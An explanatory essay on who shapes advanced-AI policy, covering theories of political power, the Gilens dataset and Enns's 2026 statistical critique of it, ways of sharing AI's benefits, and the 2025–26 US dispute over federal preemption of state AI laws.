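# Who shapes policy on advanced AI, and how access to it could be shared

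## Who decides about AI, and what there is to share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all economically important mental work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Governments are writing rules for AGI and for the systems that may lead to it. Two questions about these rules are whether the wealthy and powerful will shape them more than other people do, and how the use, ownership and proceeds of advanced AI could be spread more widely. The questions are linked because the rules help determine who gains from AI, and those who gain can spend some of their gains on influencing later rules.

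Very few companies build frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest ones available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models released by four American companies that year up to mid-November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. These counts give an idea of the pace but are a poor guide to quality. Chinese companies follow some months behind with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) reports that investors worry these models are closing the gap, though the firm's analysts expect the leading American companies to keep an advantage. Even very rich companies outside the leading group buy from it. Apple announced in January that it would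 base its future models on Google's Gemini, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026).

The number of companies building advanced AI may not stay so small. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes several possible markets. In one, the cost of training falls sharply and many firms catch up. In another, each generation of models needs more data, capital and compute (the chips and running time needed to train or use AI models), and only the largest companies can continue. Gahntz considers it unsettled which market will emerge. The outcome also matters politically, because three or four companies can agree on a lobbying position more easily than fifty can.

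### What will happen and what ought to

The economist Anthony Downs (1957) complained in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that his colleagues had written a good deal about what governments should do but had mostly assumed that governments would do it. He pointed out that the people who run a government have their own motives, which need explaining like anyone else's.

Arguments about AI also confuse predictions about who will get their way with judgments about who should. Someone can predict that AI companies will get most of what they want from Congress and still deplore it, or believe that engineers should have more weight than voters on technical points of safety and still expect that they won't get it. A record of who won past disputes is evidence for the prediction but almost no evidence for the moral judgment. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether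 democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, which no study of lobbying could answer.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) sets out a fiscal threshold for sharing the proceeds of automation, using a universal basic income as the benchmark, and concedes that its equations cannot show whether anyone ought to share those proceeds, or with whom. Prediction still matters to people whose interest is mainly moral, because even a just plan for sharing is weak if it works only when legislators ignore their largest donors.

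### Three accounts of power

Elite theorists hold that a small group at the top of the main institutions makes the most important decisions. In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) found this group in the United States among the heads of the large corporations, the military and the executive branch. He thought professional politicians in Congress had fallen to the middle levels of power. Mills avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it implies that an economic class rules politically, whereas he saw an uneasy coalition whose members often had some independence of one another. Similar origins and careers helped to hold the coalition together. He did not think the arrangement was permanent. In his account, farm groups and labor unions had contested the power of business in the 1930s, and elected politicians had balanced these competing interests.

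Domhoff, in *The Class-Domination Theory of Power*, gives the owners of businesses and income-producing land a more central place. He proposes three signs of a powerful group: its members have more than their share of what people value, they hold more than their share of governing positions, and they win when policies are in dispute. He is convinced only when all three signs point to the same group. He estimates that the American upper class, at most 1 percent of the population, owns 35 to 40 percent of privately held wealth. He defines domination as the ability to set the terms on which everyone else must operate, which is less than complete control.

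A follower of Mills would expect company chiefs, the White House and defense officials to settle the large questions about AI among themselves, citing national security as the reason, while Congress argues over the rest. A follower of Domhoff would expect AI companies to disagree over particular regulations but unite on taxes and labor unions. Domhoff's theory can accommodate a lot of contrary evidence. He grants that Congress passed car-safety and clean-water laws over the objections of the industries concerned, so one defeat for AI companies would be little evidence against him. Repeated defeats on issues where business was united would be much stronger evidence.

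Pluralists think power is spread among many groups, each with some resources and none in command everywhere. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, tested this idea in New Haven, Connecticut. The fifty largest property owners there, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate, so if the rich ruled anywhere, they should have ruled there. Dahl traced who had successfully proposed or vetoed policies in three areas of city business, and interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part. He found that a very small number of people had much direct influence, but he found no hidden group of rich people running the city. Most citizens had only indirect influence, which came from elected leaders keeping voters' likely reactions in mind.

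Dahl's explanation relies on a distinction between cumulative and dispersed inequalities, which also applies well to AI. Inequalities are cumulative when the people who have the most of one political resource also have the most of the others. They are dispersed when different groups have the money, the popularity and the public offices. New Haven's old patrician families had once held all of these, but by the 1950s nobody did. A pluralist would therefore expect different groups to win on different AI questions, with unions strong on one, parents or state governments on another, and companies losing fairly often.

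AI may not fit the dispersed pattern. A leading AI company has money, technical knowledge that officials lack, and a product through which many people now get their information. Those resources do seem to accumulate. But the company does not automatically have popularity, which in Dahl's New Haven let immigrant politicians of modest background take office from richer men. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz also objected to Dahl's method, arguing in 1962 that counting wins and losses in open disputes misses the power to keep a matter from becoming a dispute.

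In Downs's version of the median-voter model, parties want office for its own sake and adopt whatever policies win votes. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 and each votes for the nearer of two parties. If party A stands at 25 and party B at 75, the border between them is at 50 and they split the vote. If A moves to 45, the border moves to 60 and A wins 60 percent. B then has to move inward too, and the process stops only when both parties stand at 50, the position of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. The model leaves out money, so if it described AI policy, both parties would offer roughly what the median voter wanted, whatever their donors preferred.

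Downs knew that this result needs strong assumptions. The parties move apart if voters cluster at the two ends of the scale and stay home when their party drifts toward the center. More important for AI, the result requires voters to know what each party has done and would do. Information takes time and money to get, and since one vote almost never decides an election, it is rational for most people not to seek it. People who can afford to supply information select it to suit themselves, and so sway more votes than their own. Parties also need money for persuasion and can get it by selling policy favors. Downs concluded that if wealth is unequal and information is costly, influence must be unequal too, even if no one is foolish or dishonest.

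So even the model that gives ordinary voters the most influence provides a reason to expect the wealthy to have more influence than their numbers warrant. It also suggests that this advantage should be largest on technical rules that few people follow, such as how much computing power triggers a reporting duty, and smallest on matters that people notice without trying, such as lost jobs or a data center next door. AI is also only one of dozens of issues on which voters choose a party, so even a clear majority view on it may have little effect on an election.

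All three accounts are consistent with rich people often winning. They differ over what happens when business is united and most of the public disagrees with it. Political scientists have tried to settle the dispute by measuring responsiveness, which is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as a group's support for it rises. They disagree about how to interpret the results.

### From wealth to policy

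Money can influence policy in several ways, most visibly through election spending. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Domhoff thinks money matters most in party primaries, where it can help decide who reaches the general election.

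Lobbyists try to influence officials already in office through information, friendship and sometimes, as Domhoff notes, the promise of a well-paid job later. In 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper the year before, arguing that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the European Union's draft AI Act. The final law put general-purpose models in a category of their own. It is hard to tell from outside how much OpenAI's paper contributed to that, and nearly all evidence about lobbying has the same problem.

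Agenda setting is influence over which proposals get considered, as distinct from which of them pass. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September the subcommittee's two leading members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for AI legislation that included a licensing system. They may have decided on licensing without his testimony, but few citizens with a different idea had the chance to spend a whole morning presenting it to the same senators.

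Supplying expertise is a slower and less conspicuous way to influence policy. Domhoff describes a network of foundations, think tanks and discussion groups through which wealthy donors pay for research, get to know the experts and recommend them to government. Something similar exists for AI. The foundation then called Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped pay for fellowships that placed people with AI knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its AI work concerned catastrophic risks, which set it against investors who wanted lighter rules. There were wealthy people on both sides, which is one reason to be careful with the phrase "what the wealthy want."

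Ownership of the technology is a different kind of route because it needs no official's consent. Where no law covers a matter, the owner decides it. In 2026 Amazon published the weights of one of its models, as Shivam reports, while its rivals kept the weights of their leading models private. No US law required either choice. Companies have also decided which customers may use their strongest models. A legislature can take such decisions away from a company by passing a law, but until it does, the company's policy is the only one. Older forms of elite theory, which focus on government, offer rather little on this point.

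### Income, ownership, use and a say

People who want to "share AI" or "democratize" it often mean different things. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished between democratizing AI's use, development, profits and governance, and warned that pursuing one of these goals can conflict with pursuing another. Benefit sharing means passing the gains or the use of AI to people or countries that do not develop it. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* similarly divides this into sharing resources such as computing power and data, sharing access to the systems, and sharing some of the money.

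For questions of policy it helps to distinguish four things:

- Income from AI, such as a cash payment out of taxes on AI companies.
- Ownership of AI firms, directly or through a fund.
- Use of the models, including the best ones.
- A say in decisions, whether inside a company or through government.

Predistribution spreads ownership, skills or access before income is earned, rather than taxing and transferring the income afterwards. Its attraction is that shareholders have a legal claim on future profits and can usually sell their shares, while a payment funded by taxes lasts only as long as legislators keep voting for it.

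Suppose the US government set up a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and gave it 5 percent of OpenAI. A recent private financing round valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, which retells an article in The Economist. The stake would be worth $65 billion. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year to some 270 million adults, each would receive a little under $10. These adults would have a small income from AI and would be owners in a loose sense, but they could not sell their parts of the stake, and the fund's managers would cast any votes attached to the shares. If the company reserved its best model for selected customers, the dividend would not give recipients access to it. Nor would it give them more influence over what the company builds. A payment a hundred times larger would change their lives a good deal,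 but it would not change their ownership rights, their access to the model or their influence over the company.

Someone who uses a chatbot free of charge has access to a model but no income from it, no share in the firm and no say in decisions about it. Open weights go further, since anyone may run and alter the model. Yet *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that a freely licensed system can remain out of reach of most people when the data, computing infrastructure and skills needed to run it are elsewhere. A village clinic with no servers, for example, can do little with the permission an open license gives.

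Critics of benefit sharing object most strongly that recipients have no say in decisions. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that "sharing" may mirror dependency, with one side giving, the other receiving, and control staying where it was. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* makes a similar point about public finance. AI profits may depend on workers, data, energy and natural resources in many countries, so the country where a company has its headquarters is not the only one with a claim to tax them. Collecting the money efficiently does not make its distribution fair unless the communities that supplied those things are also represented. Defenders can fairly reply that a poor household may prefer cash this year to a seat on a committee. But a household with no say cannot stop legislators or company directors from ending the payments.

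## Does US policy follow the rich? A dataset read two ways

To find out whose wishes American law follows, Martin Gilens, a political scientist then at Princeton, and a team of assistants collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favored or opposed a particular change in federal policy. They then searched news reports, government records and congressional publications to see whether the government had made the change within four years. The resulting dataset covers 1,779 proposals, including cuts in Medicare and a fence along the whole Mexican border.

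Gilens estimated support for each proposal at three points in the income distribution: the 10th percentile (people who are quite poor), the 50th, and the 90th (people he called affluent). In 1995, for example, 84 percent of the affluent and 71 percent of the poor wanted to give the president a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending bill. Gilens could then use these estimates to test whose support best predicted what the government later did.

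Gilens published the result in a 2005 article and developed it in a 2012 book, *Affluence and Influence*. He found that where income groups disagreed, policy followed the affluent fairly well and bore almost no relation to what poor or middle-income people wanted. This became one of the best-known claims in political science. More than 8,250 academic works have cited his research on the subject, according to *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) by Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell and co-founder of a polling firm. Enns thinks the claim rests on a statistical mistake, and that nobody can tell from these data whether rich and poor have equal influence.

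### How Gilens reached his result

People of different incomes mostly like and dislike the same proposals. Across the dataset, support among the affluent and support among the middle have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. For the affluent and the poor the figure is 0.84. (A correlation of 0.94 does not mean that the groups agree 94 percent of the time, as the podcast Strength In Numbers put it in a summary of Enns's work.)

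Such similar opinions make influence hard to detect. If every group wants a tax cut and Congress passes one, we can't tell from the vote whose wishes mattered. Gilens therefore kept only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. That left him 723 proposals for comparing the affluent with the poor and 322 for comparing the affluent with middle-income people.

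He then measured responsiveness with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with some other quantity. The coefficient, which is on a logarithmic scale, was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. This means that as support among the affluent rises from 30 to 70 percent, the estimated chance of adoption rises from 24 to 41 percent. The same increase among the poor raises it from 34 to 35 percent. Middle-income people did no better than the poor, with a coefficient of −0.01.

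In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page kept all 1,779 proposals and put three possible influences into one model: average citizens, the affluent and organized interest groups. For the interest groups, they counted how many powerful organizations favored each proposal and how many opposed it, using logarithms so that the eleventh group on a side added less than the second group did. Each influence predicted policy on its own. In the combined model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. When the other two influences were neutral, a proposal had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favored it and a 45 percent chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 percent however many average citizens favored the proposal.

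The two authors concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial influence of their own, while average citizens have little or none. They also noted, in a qualification many headlines left out, that average citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent usually want them too. Their claim was about who causes policy, so it is compatible with a fairly contented public. In their model, all three influences together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

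### Objections before 2026

Early critics attacked the mathematics of the combined model. When two groups' opinions move together, a regression has little information to separate their effects. Without correction, the model gave average citizens a coefficient of −0.93, which would mean their support made a policy less likely to pass. Gilens and Page called this implausible and blamed errors in the survey figures that affected both groups at once. Their near-zero result for average citizens came after they adjusted for these errors. Enns argues that the adjustment is almost certainly too large and that the result depends heavily on its size.

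However, correlated opinions alone make a regression's estimates less precise without biasing them, and the margins of error in the 2014 article were small. An early simulation suggested that the method would often miss substantial influence by the middle, but it kept only about one in twenty of its artificial datasets, and in those average citizens had unusually weak influence. With this filter removed and one other mistake corrected, the method missed such influence in fewer than 1 percent of runs. The objection about survey error is more serious.

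Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, took a simpler approach and counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the affluent were on the same side for 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90 percent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent got 15 conservative policies over the middle's objections, but also 8 liberal ones, including access to the abortion pill RU-486.

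That near tie makes the middle look a little stronger than it was, because in 67 of its 87 wins it wanted to keep things as they were, which is easier in Washington than changing them. Changes that only the affluent wanted passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle wanted. If both kinds of proposal had passed at the same rate, the affluent would have won about 87 disputes instead of 98, so by this count their advantage was about 11 decisions in 22 years. Branham and colleagues warn that small advantages can accumulate. Proposals that only the poor favored did worse, passing 19 percent of the time.

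Counting wins also has a weakness, because the dataset's entries are survey questions and some of them overlap. At least nine concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate win for the affluent.

In 2015, Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* had already raised a different objection. Politicians with limited time and money have to choose among popular proposals, so it matters which ones people want most. In the paper's hypothetical example, 60 percent of the affluent and 72 percent of the middle want more money for schools, while 40 percent of the affluent and 52 percent of the middle want a higher minimum wage. The two groups are 12 points apart on both proposals, so Gilens would have counted both as disagreements. Yet a politician who could pass only one would choose schools, whichever group she cared about. Even among actual proposals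 with a gap above 10 points, the correlation between affluent and middle-income support was 0.68. The middle could therefore do about as well as the affluent even if Congress ignored its views.

In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replied that he had never denied this. He distinguishes a group's influence over policy from the match between policy and the group's wishes. Someone who happens to want what the powerful want will often get it, but if she has no influence of her own, she will lose out when they want something else. I think most readers would accept this distinction, but it remained unclear whether Gilens had measured influence correctly.

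### Simpson's paradox

The 2026 article starts from an equation that is standard in this field:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Policy is the chance that a proposal becomes law, and Preferences is a group's support for it. The slope β measures how responsive policy is to that support. The intercept α is the baseline chance, which does not depend on support, and e covers everything else. Gilens claimed that the slope is steep for the affluent and flat for everyone else.

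A made-up example shows how a slope can mislead. Suppose a legislature considers four equally large batches of proposals.

| Keener group | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In both halves of the table, where the rich are keener and where the poor are keener, an extra 20 points of support among the poor goes with an extra 10 points of adoption. But if a researcher pools all four batches and looks only at support among the poor, adoption falls as that support rises, from 40 percent at 30 percent support to 35 percent at 50 percent support (the average of two batches) and 30 percent at 70 percent support. The poor then seem to reduce the chances of the proposals they favor.

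Pooling has the opposite effect on the rich. At 30, 50 and 70 percent support among them, adoption is 20, 35 and 50 percent. Adoption therefore rises 15 points for every 20 points of support, compared with 10 points in each half of the table. This happens because support among the rich is 20 points higher than among the poor in the batches that pass more often, and 20 points lower in the others. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

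Enns found the same conditions in Gilens's data. At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, and there were more of them. Keeping only proposals with a gap above 10 points made the problem worse, because proposals the affluent liked more then had to have less than 90 percent support among the poor, while those the poor liked more had to have more than 10 percent. Proposals very popular with the poor therefore came mostly from the set the poor liked more, which passed less often.

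The simplest remedy is to let the two sets have different starting levels. Enns did this by adding a variable, which he calls a group intercept, that equals 1 when the affluent support a proposal more than the poor do and 0 when the poor support it more. With the same 723 proposals, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. In the new estimates, when support among the poor goes from 30 to 70 percent, the chance of adoption rises from 16 to 25 percent for proposals the poor support more and from 38 to 51 percent for those the affluent support more.

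He also tested Gilens's method on data for which he knew the right answer. He generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages and correlations as the real one, and the same higher starting level for proposals that the affluent liked more. In all of them he gave the poor and the affluent equal influence, a coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's procedure should have found two equal slopes, but its median estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's own results.

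As another check, Enns discarded proposals until the two sets had the same spread of support, which gave coefficients of 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The evidence for the middle is less consistent. The coefficient for this group rises from −0.01 to 0.66 after matching, but only to 0.25 with the group intercept, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The method also gives strange results for groups other than the poor. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that women's opinions had no effect on policy, or even a negative one, although women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. When applied to parties, it shows no clear policy response to Democrats or independents over two decades. The coefficients for all three groups are positive once Enns adds the group intercept. Anyone who still trusts the original method on income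 has to explain why it would work for income but fail for sex and party.

Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to European countries, including Wouter Schakel for the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen for Norway, also found large differences between income groups. These findings would be important if they held up, because parties in those countries depend much less on private donors, so campaign money could hardly be the main explanation. But any error in Gilens's method could affect these results too, so they need the same checks. Enns cites other work, including a comparative study by Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen, in which the middle class does rather well.

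### What the correction leaves open

Enns warns that the new coefficients, 0.33 and 0.31, do not prove that rich and poor count equally. In another simulation, he gave all the influence to the affluent and none to the poor, then applied his matching method. The poor still had a coefficient of 0.31. When he gave all the influence to the poor, the affluent had a coefficient of 0.31. This happens because the groups' opinions are so similar that each group gets credit for the other's influence. Gilens's method can miss real influence, but the corrected methods can produce a positive coefficient for a group that has none.

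Even after the correction, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass (α). The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this point in a May 2026 blog post on Enns's article. He accepted the criticism of the method but doubted that it changed the political conclusions much. He suggested that most people had always taken "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative statement.

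Enns replied that a higher starting level differs from responsiveness and may not benefit the affluent at all. In 1986, only 17 percent of the affluent wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million. Because just 6 percent of the poor wanted it, the cut counts as a proposal that the affluent liked more, and so as one with better odds. Those better odds would not benefit the affluent, since more than four in five of them opposed the cut. Aid for students who could not afford college had the support of 81 percent of the affluent, but its odds were worse because the poor supported it even more.

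In the data, when two proposals have equal support among the affluent, the one that the poor like less has the better chance of passing. This is odd under any theory. If officials simply followed the affluent, the two proposals would have equal chances, and officials are unlikely to check what the poor want in order to do the opposite. Something else probably makes these proposals easier to pass. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggests the wider political environment, including lobbies, the very rich and politicians' own opinions. Terry Bouricius, a political theorist who commented on the article, points out that nearly all members of Congress are in the top tenth by income. They may vote as affluent people would like without responding to anyone.

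Gelman and Enns are therefore both partly right. Outcomes lean toward what affluent people like more than poor people do, which is close to what many citizens mean when they say that the rich rule. But nobody has shown that the opinions of the affluent cause the lean. Enns's simulation of "equal influence" also includes this lean, so readers who attribute it to wealthy people will not consider the simulated influence very equal. Gilens gave Enns comments on the article, but neither he nor Page seems to have published a reply.

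### The affluent and the superrich

A household at the 90th percentile of income made about $155,000 in 2022, which two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn between them. Such couples live comfortably, but they do not finance super PACs, and it would be surprising if people like them dominated American politics.

Gilens and Page knew that their affluent respondents were not very rich and used them as a stand-in for the truly wealthy. They reasoned that where the top tenth differ from average citizens, this group probably differs in the same direction and by more. Their evidence was a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, in which the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. This comparison slightly favors their argument, because the top 2 percent are part of the top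 10 percent.

Enns used a rare survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, their views correlated with the general public's at 0.67. In Gilens's data, the views of the affluent and the middle correlate at 0.94. If both figures held for the same set of issues, the correlation between the affluent and the superrich could not be higher than about 0.88. The affluent would then resemble the middle more than the superrich, and would be a poor stand-in for the superrich. The two figures come from different questions asked in different years, so the comparison strongly suggests this but doesn't prove it.

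In a later book, Page and Gilens wrote that they suspected much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. They may be right, but they could not test this because ordinary polls reach almost no one that rich. Enns also thinks the superrich probably have undue influence. He adds that they may use it against the affluent as well as the poor, which would be more worrying than what Gilens reported.

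### The public and organized business

Since the income groups are too alike to separate, Enns finally treated the public as one group and compared it with organized interests, which is easier because interest groups' positions have almost no correlation with public opinion. He put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated coefficients of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups such as the Chamber of Commerce, and 1.11 for mass-based groups such as labor unions, the retirees' organization AARP and the National Rifle Association. The difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant.

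Public opinion therefore predicts policy even after accounting for what business wants, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't matter. But in the same estimates, a few dozen business organizations have about as much weight as the entire population, and roughly twice as much as the mass-based groups. "The public" also includes the affluent, so its coefficient cannot show which members of the public counted. Enns himself says nobody can know whether this is the true model.

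### What to expect for AI policy

AI laws are too few and too recent to supply a dataset like Gilens's, so any forecast has to rely on data about older issues. The safest lesson from those issues is that even widely supported changes often take years to pass. When majorities of the poor, the middle class and the affluent all favored a change, it passed within four years only 40 percent of the time, Branham and colleagues report. When all three opposed a change, it still passed 24 percent of the time. Broad support for a new AI rule should therefore improve its chances, but the rule is still more likely to fail than to pass within four years. Delay benefits those who are content with the present rules. On many AI questions, that means the companies, which decide for themselves when no law applies.

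Income may not be the main dividing line on AI policy. A couple earning $155,000 from salaries has more in common with other employees who fear for their jobs than with the founders of an AI company. If opinion on AI resembles opinion on other subjects, the affluent and the middle will agree on most proposals, and firms and their largest investors will clash more sharply with nearly everyone else, or with each other. The estimates for business groups are therefore the most relevant here. They are based on the number of organizations in favor minus the number opposed, so they imply a large effect when companies are united and little effect when they are split.

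The polls in Gilens's data cover matters that survey firms thought worth asking about, which seldom include technical rules. If Downs was right about the effort it takes to become informed, the public's coefficient of 3.11 is probably too high for such rules. It also doesn't cover proposals that never reached the agenda.

Even a popular law can serve the industry it regulates. Larry Bartels, a political scientist who has reached conclusions similar to Gilens's, gave the example of Medicare drug coverage in Boston Review. The public liked the idea of adding prescription drugs to Medicare, but the law Congress passed to do so also barred the government from negotiating drug prices, which was worth a great deal to the drug companies. A dataset of yes-or-no questions records such a law as a success for public opinion. Similarly, a law might require the safety tests that most voters favor for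 powerful AI models but let the companies choose the tests.

The dataset is least useful for judging the influence of billionaires, because it contains almost none of them and ends in 2002, eight years before super PACs existed. A handful of AI investors may well get their way in Congress, but the evidence for that has to come from what they spent and what they got in return. People can also no longer cite Gilens as proof that Congress ignores the public altogether.

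## The fight over state AI laws in the United States

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Many AI companies have wanted it since at least March 2025, when OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The companies have said so openly and President Trump has wanted it too, so what Congress and the states did next is a fair test of the industry's ability to get the policies it wants.

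Delay in Congress usually helps companies, but on preemption it helped their opponents. States could regulate AI as they liked unless Congress passed a law overriding them, so the industry needed Congress to act, and opponents only had to block its bills.

### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

Republicans first tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. His version would have taken federal money from states that enforced such laws, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed every attempt at preemption since. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the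 moratorium.

The industry was stronger than the vote margin suggests. Cruz had negotiated a five-year version with Blackburn, and when she abandoned the deal, he too voted to remove the moratorium. Still, the opposition was broad. Seventeen Republican governors had written against the moratorium, and the industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a ten-year ban too blunt.

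House Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Members who dislike a rider may have to accept it to get the rest of the bill. Kleinman criticized the plan in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, saying that officials were acting for a handful of Silicon Valley executives. Congress passed the bill without the rider.

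On December 11, 2025, Trump turned to an executive order, which needed no vote. Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, as Butler pointed out, but the order threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some money from a $42.5 billion broadband program. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt some state AI laws wherever they conflicted with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission had no such power.

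The order also called for legislation, and on March 20, 2026 the White House published a framework for it. Under it, states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, or penalize a developer when someone else used its model unlawfully. They would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and child protection, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the framework also opposed a new federal agency for AI. It would therefore have freed companies from many state rules while adding few federal ones.

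Members of Congress wanted more in return for preemption. Two days earlier Blackburn had released her own draft, which would preempt some state laws but also let people injured by defective AI systems sue the developers. From then on, proposals in Congress mostly offered narrower preemption with heavier duties attached.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up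 to $1 million per violation per day.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the preemption, as did many people who wanted this kind of safety law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because it overrides so many state laws. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call (2026).

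In July the two sponsors introduced the safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties would fall on those that have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

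Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: telling the public about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A state could still require a chatbot company to check its users' ages, but not to report the theft of a model's weights. The section is much narrower than the June draft, but it has no end date, whereas the June freeze would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits, welcomed the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

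After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan changed the clause. Her November 19 outline calls for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico story cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

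The industry could still get a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules. Cruz has been negotiating a separate Senate bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Lawmakers were still divided over preemption on December 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

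Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (80,000 Hours, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the veto is a reason to expect a light-touch compromise. The veto could equally well result in no law, which would leave the states in charge.

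### What happened in the states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed a much lighter bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who disclose dangers. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, while several trade groups opposed it and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European commitments instead.

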